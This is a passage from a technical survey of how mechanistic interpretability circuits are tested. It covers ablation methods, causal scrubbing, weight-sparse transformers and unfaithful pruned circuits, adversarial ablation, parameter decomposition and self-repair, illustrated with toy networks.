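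Miller and colleagues argue that some of this variation is unavoidable because the ablation helps to define the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its mechanism is known. It calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input, so resample ablation leaves it unchanged while zero ablation removes the information. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether keeping track of positions is part of the task. Three automatic methods for finding circuits seemed to fail on this model because the reference answer assumed zero ablation, while the methods used or approximated resampling. When the researchers used resampling for both and compared edges, all three methods matched the reference answer perfectly.

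This argument is convincing for the choice of replacement value. In the indirect-object task, a test with zero ablation can include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, while a test with mean ablation takes that behavior as given. But the argument doesn't justify every difference between tests. The order of dividing and averaging has nothing to do with what the model is doing, and a circuit diagram that specifies edges should be tested on those edges.

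*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later made some of these tests more exact. It introduces statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it and whether it is minimal, and applies them to six published circuits. For two of these, it reports that removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model, so those edges were mostly unnecessary.

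Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much a looser test can overstate a circuit's accuracy. They used an automatic method to find 75 circuits for copying sequences of tokens, in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Many studies evaluate a circuit by keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including those outside the circuit, so the score can be for a much larger graph than the one in the diagram. Keeping the extra connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected ones.

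### Causal scrubbing

The tests described so far check which parts of a network matter, but not whether their labels are right. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests both. A hypothesis consists of the network's computational graph, a simpler graph of the proposed algorithm, and a mapping from the simpler graph's nodes to the network's. If two inputs give a node in the simpler graph the same value, the corresponding activations in the network should be interchangeable. The method makes as many of these exchanges as the hypothesis allows and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

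The procedure starts at the output and works backwards. For each input to a component that is important under the hypothesis, it picks a random dataset example in which that input would have the same meaning as in the current example, and takes the activation from there. It then repeats this for the inputs to that activation. For unimportant inputs, it takes the activation from any random example.

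Suppose somebody claims that B represents A exactly and that C only signals whether A is above 4/3. In a dataset where A is 1, 2 and 3, C is 0, 2 and 5. Under this claim, C signals the same thing at A = 2 and A = 3, so the method may swap its values between them. D then changes from 10 to 16 at A = 2, and from 19 to 13 at A = 3. These changes show that the claim is wrong, because C also represents how far A is above the threshold. An ordinary ablation test would not have revealed the error, since the circuit includes every neuron and would score perfectly.

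The same example shows two limitations of the test. If the dataset contained only A = 1 and A = 2, no two inputs would be equivalent for C, so the false claim would pass. Random exchanges also leave the average of D unchanged in this case, so the test works only with a measure that reflects errors on individual inputs, such as a loss.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The proposed explanation was that two heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before its partner opens. Adding details about how the first two heads do this preserved 88% of performance, adding details about the third preserved 84%, and adding both preserved 72%. A more specific hypothesis allows more exchanges, which makes the test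 harder to pass. For induction, the simple explanation recovered 35% of performance on text where induction is often helpful, and a more detailed one recovered 86%.

A good score still doesn't prove a hypothesis. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate an explanation that ignores components that make the right answer less likely, since scrambling those components may improve performance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing, in which the hypothesis specifies which paths matter but not what they represent.

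Researchers have not widely adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, one of its creators, later wrote that he still considered it the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. He thought others avoided it partly because it was awkward to implement and made their explanations look bad. His team stopped working on interpretability partly because of the low scores, and he now recommends judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had worked fairly well on small models, including one for modular arithmetic. The results partly support both views. The method helped researchers improve their account of induction, but the improved account was considerably more complicated than the original.

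### Activations the model never meets

A common objection to all these tests is that they put the network into states that don't occur in normal use. In the four-neuron network, for instance, B = 4 and C = 0 never occur together. If ablating a component damages a model's performance, the cause may be either the missing information or the unfamiliar state.

The interventionist account partly answers the objection. The network's equations apply to any values, so the result of an ablation is a fact about the network, but the objection still casts doubt on whether this fact helps explain ordinary runs. A result from an unusual state is acceptable evidence that C affects D, but claiming that the model needs C's information to do its normal work requires more care.

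One remedy is to take the replacement values from similar inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that", followed by a number and a hyphen. The model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. The rate fell to 26.9% when they fed all the attention heads a version of the number corrupted with random noise, but stayed at 88.1% when they fed the heads a different number. The noise also disrupted heads that seem to detect that a number is present. Replacing one number with another avoids this and isolates the heads that use the number's value.

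Redwood Research similarly argues for resampling because it preserves the natural spread of each activation, whereas a mean may be a value that the component never produces. But resampling several components separately can create unfamiliar combinations, such as B = 4 and C = 0. The *reward-lens* library (2026), which is for studying models that score the quality of answers, labels zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. Its documentation advises reading the results alongside those of a separate tool that accounts for divergence from normal activations.

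Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing a component's output with the constant that minimizes the ablated model's expected loss. A constant can't carry information about the current input, and choosing it this way avoids some of the damage a bad replacement value would cause. They found smaller circuits with lower loss using this method than with earlier kinds of ablation.

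The altered network from the AND example shows how much this can change the result. Setting C to zero or to its mean of 1 makes D equal to 0 on both inputs, so C looks essential. But fixing C at 2 gives the right outputs, 0 at A = 1 and 2 at A = 2, and so does fixing B at 4. Optimal ablation would therefore show that neither C nor B needs to vary on these inputs when each is tested alone, even though fixing B and C together would make D the same on both inputs. Optimal ablation shows whether a network could do without a component's information, given the best possible substitute, but it doesn't show that the unmodified network ignores that information.

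## Can a small circuit pass these tests and still misdescribe the model?

Researchers often find a circuit by searching automatically for the smallest part of a network that can still perform a task when everything else is ablated. Because the search selects for circuits that pass this ablation test, a circuit's score on it is weak evidence that the full model works the same way. Some of the clearest evidence on how much this matters comes from transformers that a team at OpenAI trained to have unusually simple circuits, and from a replication that compared such circuits with the full model.

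### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They started with a dense network, in which almost every weight is non-zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping a smaller share as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each neuron therefore exchanges information with only a few channels of the residual stream (the numbers the stream holds for each token), which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many channels.

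In the online post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains that sparse weights are a straightforward way to avoid interference weights, but that models with sparse weights take a great deal of computation to train. Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

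The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" should follow the variable's name.

For each task, an optimisation procedure learned an on-off switch for every node, to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. Each node was a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The procedure fixed each switched-off node at its average value over the training data. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The team also rescaled the pruned model's output scores to reduce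 its loss, but say it is unclear whether this is principled in general.

Circuits in the sparse model had roughly 16 times fewer edges than circuits in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The team also ablated the circuits' nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact, and performance on the tasks fell severely. So these circuits were sufficient for the tasks under mean ablation, and they were also necessary.

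Sparse weights don't always lead to small circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from vision transformers after training made their circuits larger on average. In one model, removing the smallest 70% of weights increased the average circuit's share of all nodes by 3.75 percentage points. These experiments used a different kind of data and much less sparsity than Gao's, among other differences. One plausible explanation is that a network has to be trained with sparse weights to organise itself around few connections.

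### Closing a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and performs its task almost perfectly. Strings in this task begin straight after a parenthesis, and the model has one token for a parenthesis with a double quote and another for a parenthesis with a single quote. The circuit works in two steps:

1. At the opening quote, two neurons in the first MLP respond. The quote detector is positive for both kinds of quote. The quote classifier is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
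2. At the end of the string, an attention head gives most of its attention to the token where the quote detector responded, and copies the classifier's value from there. A positive value favours a closing double quote and a negative value favours a single one.

In a made-up example, the classifier is 1 at an opening double quote, −1 at an opening single quote and 0 at every other token. If the head gives 95% of its attention to the opening quote, it copies 0.95 or −0.95. If it spread its attention equally over 20 tokens, it would copy only 0.05 or −0.05. The sign would still be right, so a later step could amplify the signal and produce the right answer.

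Gao and colleagues say they are confident that this is how the model closes strings in their task. Their explanation makes the simplification that the head's query at the last token (the signal that determines what the head attends to) is always the same. They checked this by fixing the query at a constant on all the training data, which raised the loss less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero.

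Only 9 of the 41 edges connecting the circuit's four main components to the rest of the network belong to the circuit. The labels may therefore hold for this task without describing everything the components do. Across the full training data, the team found that only some nodes had exactly one meaning. A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, examines individual weights across all the training data instead of one task at a time.

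### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. Each opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head averages the detector's activation over all the tokens so far and writes the result to the residual stream as a measure of nesting depth. A later head promotes the double bracket if this measure exceeds a threshold.

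An average is an odd way to count, and it makes errors predictable. Suppose the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
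| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (wrong) |

These numbers are invented, but the model made both kinds of error. An unmatched bracket in a comment led it to close a flat list with two brackets. The unpruned model also failed on long nested lists, and its failures correlated with the activation of the channel that stores nesting depth.

This is better evidence than a high score on the original task, because the explanation predicted how the unmodified model would behave on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness isn't limited to sparse models, which seems right, but it also means that someone could have found the failure without knowing this circuit. The link to the depth channel is more convincing because it is more specific.

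The published diagram is simpler than the mechanism. The team removed some components by hand that seemed redundant, and rescaled two nodes to compensate. The team warns that rescaling can hide superposition if used freely. The six channels in the main account have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the account leaves out have another 1,217. The team interpreted only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

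To connect sparse models to ordinary ones, the team also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's quote classifier from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quote. This shows that the two models' activations correspond in a useful way, but it doesn't show that the dense model uses the same circuit.

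Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. In early experiments, a circuit was much less likely to pass if they gave the unneeded nodes varying values from the training data instead of averages. They defend using averages, called mean ablation, partly by arguing that unfamiliar activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so the test is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is.

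### When the circuit and the model disagree

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) soon posed a serious challenge to that defence. Jacob Drori trained weight-sparse transformers on simple stories and pruned them with nearly the same method. He used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in sentences with two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the question task, two of the three did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

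Drori then replaced the first task with a nonsense one. After a prompt such as "when rita went to the woods", the right answer was now "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. A circuit of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95% of the time, although training on stories should not teach a model to do this. The first task needed only about 10 nodes, so a circuit's size is still some evidence of whether the behaviour is real. But a researcher who saw only the 30-node circuit and its score might well have believed that the model contained a mechanism for the nonsense task.

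He also compared the internals of the pruned and original models. In the original, one attention head attends strongly from the last word to the name, as expected if the model is choosing a pronoun. In the pruned model, the same head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. This still works because the remaining nodes pass on almost nothing from tokens other than the name, much as in the string example, where the head copied only 0.05. The pruned circuit answers correctly without an important step that the original model performs.

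Some nodes also changed meaning after pruning. One node was negative for female names in the pruned model but positive for male names in the original. Another separated questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the original its value at the end of a sentence didn't show which kind of sentence it was. Any label based on the pruned model would misdescribe these nodes in the original. This error is easy to miss because researchers naturally look at activations in the circuit they are trying to explain.

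The last problem appeared in the circuits' answers. In the two-name task, a typical sentence is "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Pruning used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so two rules fitted equally well:

- match the gender of the first name;
- choose the opposite gender to the second name.

The rules disagree when both people have the same gender. On such sentences the full model was right 81% of the time, compared with 89% when the genders differed, so it could not have relied on the opposite-gender rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits followed the opposite-gender rule and failed almost completely when the genders matched. They had a rule that worked on the examples used for pruning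 but was not the rule the model used.

### How a search can find the wrong circuit

An extension of the four-neuron network shows how this can happen. We add two neurons, E and F, which cancel each other out:

E = F = ReLU(5A)

D = ReLU(1.5B + 2C + E − F)

D has the same value as before on every input. However, a search that sets the other neurons to zero can now choose among more circuits:

| Neurons that keep their normal values | D when A = 1 | D when A = 2 |
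|---|---|---|
| All four | 3 | 10 |
| B and C | 3 | 10 |
| E | 5 | 10 |
| B, C and F | 0 | 0 |

If the dataset contains only A = 2, the search will select E alone, because that one neuron gives a perfect result. E also passes the necessity test, since removing it from the full network lowers D from 10 to 0. Yet the circuit gives the wrong answer when A = 1, and it omits F, which cancels E in the full network. If the task were to compute D = 5A for every A, E would again score perfectly, although the network doesn't compute that function.

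Ablating a random set of neurons would usually have damaged the output, as Gao and colleagues expected. But a search tries a very large number of sets and keeps the rare ones that work. A network with 1,000 nodes has about 10³⁰¹ subsets, so some are likely to work by chance.

Normalisation may make such accidents easier to find. In Drori's models, pruning made the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation step magnified what remained. A few nodes that had contributed only slightly to the right answer could then determine it. When he fixed the scaling factors at their full-model values, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. Fixing the factors improved one model's circuits on same-gender sentences but made another's worse, so it did not solve the problem. Gao's models also rescale the residual stream, but it is unclear whether the effect is as large there.

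Drori's experiments also have limits. His models had only two layers, whereas most of Gao's had eight. He mainly used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits. He later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it needed about 100 nodes even for the simple pronoun task. The 100 runs shared one set of tuned settings for each model and task, so they weren't fully independent. Drori also stresses that his results show a flaw in the pruning method and are little evidence about whether training sparse models is worthwhile. I would add that the necessity test can't be run on the nonsense task, because the full model doesn't have that behaviour in the first place.

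Readers of the post mostly accepted its main point. One called the changes in nodes and attention patterns very clear evidence, but was surprised by the zero ablation result because their team had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. Another said they had seen similar things when pruning graphs of components from parameter decomposition, a method that splits up a network's weights. This reader thought that ablating many nodes in a very large graph can produce almost any result, because one can choose important nodes whose effects cancel. They suspected a similar problem in recent work on circuits of neurons but had not checked.

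### Random networks as a control

Researchers can test whether a method finds real structure by applying it where there is none. In a well-known neuroscience study, scientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. With so many measurements, some will match by chance unless the analysis corrects for the number of comparisons.

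Méloux and others argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability has the same problem. They report that several kinds of method, including some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against alternative explanations.

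In related work on feature labels, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap and others, 2025) reports that common automatic scores do not distinguish trained networks from random ones. According to Joshi and colleagues, these scores measure how well a label predicts when a feature activates. A feature of a random network can still respond to a recognisable kind of text, because the network's input is real text. A label that predicts a feature's activation well is therefore no evidence that the network learned to use the feature.

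For circuits, the equivalent control is to run the same search on a network with random weights. Drori cites earlier work on images in which a similar search got good performance from a random network just by choosing which parts to keep. One reader objected that this was merely the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large networks contain small subnetworks that can learn a task well. The reader argued that one of enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will work as a screw, but that a screw's shape can still tell us something about its purpose. Someone replied that in the lottery ticket experiments researchers train the subnetwork after finding it, whereas in the work Drori cited the weights stayed random, and the reader accepted this correction.

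Some causal tests can distinguish a trained network from a random one. Vig and colleagues found gender bias in GPT-2 small, but almost none in a copy with random weights. They measured the effect of a fixed change to the prompt, and did not search for components that would produce a desired answer. Controls are more important when a search has more freedom to choose components.

A nonsense task is a different kind of control, useful because it leaves the trained weights in place. If a real task and a nonsense task of similar difficulty need circuits of about the same size, the circuit for the real task is weak evidence of a learned mechanism. Neither control would catch the opposite-gender rule, though, because the full model does perform that task, in a different way.

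### Ablating the rest in every combination

The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit at once. If those components really are irrelevant, ablating any selection of them, or partly weakening them, should also leave the output unchanged. Adversarial ablation is a stronger test that checks for this. A large network has too many combinations to try them all, so researchers use an optimisation procedure to look for the worst one.

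Suppose somebody claims that only E matters in the extended network when A = 2. Ablating B, C and F leaves D at 10, but ablating only B and C gives 10 − 10 = 0, so the claim fails. The circuit of B and C also fails, because ablating E but not F lowers D to 0. With neurons as the units, all four count as important even though E and F cancel each other out. A better choice of units can avoid this.

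Bushnaq and colleagues use another example to show why ablating everything at once is too weak a test. Suppose a researcher invents a separate set of weights for each input in the dataset, designed to give the model's answer on that input alone, and then adds one more set so that all the sets sum to the real weights. The researcher claims that only an input's own set matters for that input. Ablating all the other sets still gives the model's answer on every input, but the explanation is a lookup table that can be written without examining how the model works.

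Adversarial ablation rules this out because the sets for other inputs must also be harmless when they stay in place. If the set for one input remains active while the model processes another, it will generally disturb the answer. The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. If one collection of parts explains the answer to one prompt and another collection explains the answer to a second, both collections together should still give both answers. Without this property, researchers could explain thousands of prompts separately and still have no account of the whole model.

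### Splitting a network's weights into parts

Parameter decomposition looks for parts that meet this standard. It splits each table of weights W into simpler tables that add up to the original:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each uvᵀ is a rank-one component. It takes a sum of its inputs weighted by v and writes the result in the direction u. Δ is whatever the components leave out, and training keeps it small. There may be more components than W has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share neurons.

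In the extended network, the weights from B, C, E and F into D are 1.5, 2, 1 and −1. One way to split them is

(1.5, 2, 1, −1) = (1.5, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 2, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, −1)

The last component reads E − F, which is always zero, so removing or weakening it changes nothing, whatever happens to the other two. The split therefore recovers the simple account of D in terms of B and C, which was impossible while E and F were separate units. Unlike a transcoder, it also keeps the network's own layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an artificial example of a transcoder that shortens a chain of steps while matching the behaviour.

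A component may matter on some inputs and not on others. When A = 1, for example, C is zero, so the component (0, 2, 0, 0) is not needed. A second network therefore looks at the model's activations and predicts a causal importance g for each component at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). During training, the method multiplies each component by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, m is 1 and the component stays as it is. If g is 0, m equals r, so the component may be present, absent or anything in between. Training rewards decompositions in which few components are important and the output barely changes under different choices of r.

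Successive versions of the method have handled these ablations differently. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) used attributions to decide which parts mattered. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaced the attributions with learned importance values and chose r at random. The latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also uses an optimiser to find values of r that change the output as much as possible. The developers added this after finding that decompositions trained only on random ablations could still fail badly on deliberately chosen ones.

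Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 components that were active at least occasionally, with an average of 205 important at each token. With all of these components in place, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. When they weakened each component according to its predicted importance, with the least important weakened most, the loss rose to 2.99, about the original model's loss after 9.4% of its training. The small set of important components therefore reproduces the model only roughly.

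### What a small graph leaves out

The decomposition allows a direct comparison between the usual test and the adversarial one. For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers looked for the smallest set of components that would still predict "her" with all the others ablated. Six were enough, and they raised the probability to 0.895. The same six also worked for "The lady lost her crown". But when an optimiser chose which of the other components to ablate, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

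They then repeated the search with adversarial ablation, which kept 150 components. Ablating the rest in the usual way raised the probability of "her" to almost 1, while ablating them adversarially lowered it to 0.443. The larger set is still not quite complete, but it is far less fragile than the smaller one.

The six components form two routes that are also the strongest in the larger graph. One carries the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. It is a mistake to treat these routes as the whole mechanism, because they leave out the components that suppress other predictions. That omission may be why they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does. A circuit that outperforms the model it is supposed to explain may likewise be missing part of the mechanism.

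An experiment on another prompt checks the two tests against the model itself. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with probability 0.547. Ablating the output components of the second attention layer (numbered layer 1) in the original model lowers this to 0.015. Removing them from the graph leaves the probability at almost 1 under the usual ablation but lowers it to 0.021 under adversarial ablation, so the usual test misses a step that the model needs. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects much of the existing work on finding circuits, though they haven't shown how often it changes published conclusions.

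They also used the decomposition to edit the model by hand. One component responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They changed its output to strongly promote the letter "o", which turns the emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked with limited effects elsewhere, which supports their account of what the component does. However, they chose an especially suitable example, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did better. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning caused less change to the nearby text than the manual edit did, but more across the dataset as a whole.

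### How strict should the test be?

Adversarial ablation can also reject a good explanation. Suppose a network has 1,000 computations that are inactive on the current input, but because of superposition half of them each add 0.01 to the output and half subtract 0.01, so their effects cancel. An adversary that removes only those that subtract changes the output by 5. All 1,000 would then seem important, although an explanation that ignored them would accurately predict the model's ordinary behaviour.

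Bushnaq and colleagues reduce this problem by making the optimiser use the same ablations on a whole batch of texts, so it has to find weaknesses that recur across many inputs and can't fit its choices to the noise on one. They don't have a general rule for how strict the test should be, but they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations researchers would plausibly make when studying or editing the model. This seems sensible, although it means a circuit could be good enough for one purpose and not for another.

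The present decomposition withstands only a fairly weak adversary. The researchers measured how far the output moved from the original model's, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. They gave the optimiser more and more steps in which to find harmful ablations:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
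| 320 | 40.22 |

All these ablations affected only components the method had classified as unimportant. Some of the damage may come from interference that a good explanation should ignore, but Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is possible. Until someone determines how much of the damage comes from such interference, "unimportant" in this decomposition means that a limited search found no serious harm from removing the component.

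## What happens when causes duplicate or cancel one another?

Ablating a neuron shows how much it matters only if nothing else in the network makes up for the loss. Consider a network in which B and C both copy the input A, and the output is

D = 1 − ReLU(1 − B − C)

When A = 1, all four neurons have the value 1. Setting either B or C to 0 leaves D at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers D to 0. Ablating B and C one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although together they produce the whole output. Gradients also fail to show their effect, because D stops changing once B + C exceeds 1. Integrated gradients with A = 0 as the baseline does show it, giving B and C an attribution of 0.5 each.

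Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when each of several causes would have been enough to produce it. In a standard example, two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability research has the same problem when it changes one component at a time. Models may store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, so the causes this method misses need not be random.

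A researcher reading the weights would conclude that B raises D, since the two minus signs on its path cancel. This is correct while B + C is below 1. For example, if B and C are both 0.4, D is 0.8, and removing either neuron lowers it to 0.4. But when A = 1, the researcher would wrongly predict that removing B lowers D. The failed ablation isn't enough reason to delete the path from a diagram, though a researcher could just as easily make that mistake.

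### Effects that do not chain

Cancellation causes the opposite error, which is to infer from a correct path that one variable affects another overall when it doesn't. Let B = A and C = A as before, but let the output be E = B − C. Raising A by 1 raises B by 1, and raising B by 1 with C held fixed raises E by 1. Both arrows in A → B → E are therefore correct, and the weights along the path multiply to 1. But A has no overall effect on E, because B and C always rise by the same amount. Claims about the single paths are still correct, since the effect is 1 through B and −1 through C.

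Mueller illustrates this with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. When A affects B and B affects the output, A does affect the output if every route from A to the output runs through B and A can give B any of its possible values. Mueller thinks single neurons will rarely meet this condition, because signals can take many routes around them. The whole residual stream at one layer might meet it, but is too large a unit to interpret.

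A search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the final output can therefore leave out the steps that build an intermediate result. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists, in which a feature for "the next item" had nothing leading to it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the output and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The search also found features for numbers inside citations, which may only reflect the text in the dataset. Mueller recommends reading each arrow as a claim about only the two components it joins, unless there is reason to think the longer chain holds.

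### Backups and counterweights

A duplicate doesn't have to be active in an ordinary run. The table compares the first network above with two others, with A = B = 1 in each before any intervention:

| | Duplicate | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation for C | C = A | C = ReLU(A − B) | C = 0.7B |
| Equation for D | D = 1 − ReLU(1 − B − C) | D = B + C | D = B − C |
| D in the intact network | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
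| D without B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D without C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D without both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D with only the connection from B to D cut | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |

The backup, C, stays at 0 until B fails. Philosophers call this preemption, and it has the same structure as the earlier second-gunman case. Ablating whole neurons gives identical results for the duplicate and the backup. Path patching can distinguish them by cutting only the connection from B to D. The backup still receives B's normal value, so it stays at 0 and D falls to 0.

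Mueller expects simple ablation to find the active cause in such cases and miss only the backup. This holds if the backup makes up for only part of the loss. In the table it makes up for all of it, so ablating B has no effect either.

In the counterweight network, B adds 1 to D and C subtracts 0.7. Ablating B also removes what C was subtracting, so D falls by only 0.3. An experimenter who expected a fall of 1 might think C had compensated for the ablation, although C only stopped subtracting from D.

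### Self-repair in language models

"Self-repair" occurs when later components appear to compensate for an ablated one. An early example was the indirect-object circuit, which has eight backup heads for its three name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating the three name movers alone changed the margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

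McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport a named person plays. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the score of the model's preferred answer with the total effect of ablating the layer by resampling its output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation may also disrupt later layers. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

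Some later MLPs, like the counterweight in the table, normally lowered the score of the preferred answer and lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating direct effect to compensation explained 92% of the variance. The team had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. This counts against an earlier suggestion that dropout causes models to learn self-repair.

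Ablating an entire layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B and a million tokens of its training data. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mainly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

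Part of this repair comes from normalisation. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, of which a head contributes 0.5. If ablating the head makes the residual stream smaller, normalisation may magnify what remains by, say, 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They also looked at the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most. Normalisation magnified the rest on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation.

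They also found neurons that partly compensate for an ablated head. In Llama-7B, the most important of these neurons often made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. But the neurons differed between prompts, so researchers can't correct for them with one fixed list.

Self-repair harms circuit discovery less than these results may suggest. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so an ablation that understates their importance will usually still identify them. Ablation is most likely to miss components near the cut-off, and components used in narrow tasks where repair may be complete.

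It is unclear why models self-repair, since nobody ablates them during ordinary use. Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that many layers refine a provisional answer in the residual stream. If one head fails to make a change, a later head that can make the same change does so instead. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names, which supports this idea. However, they saw no sign of self-repair for some basic heads, such as induction heads, so the idea doesn't seem to cover every component.

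### Is the compensation already there?

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has one clear explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that it is generally the work of counterweights that were already active. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then changed these core neurons by degrees, using a dose λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, and at λ = −1 it has its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer. At λ = 0 it is halfway between. For each later unit, they fitted the line

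contribution to the verdict = own + γλ

where "own" and γ are constants. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 at λ = 0 and 4 at λ = −1. Someone who saw only the first and last values might think that the unit had changed its role. The line suggests instead that one fixed coefficient was operating throughout.

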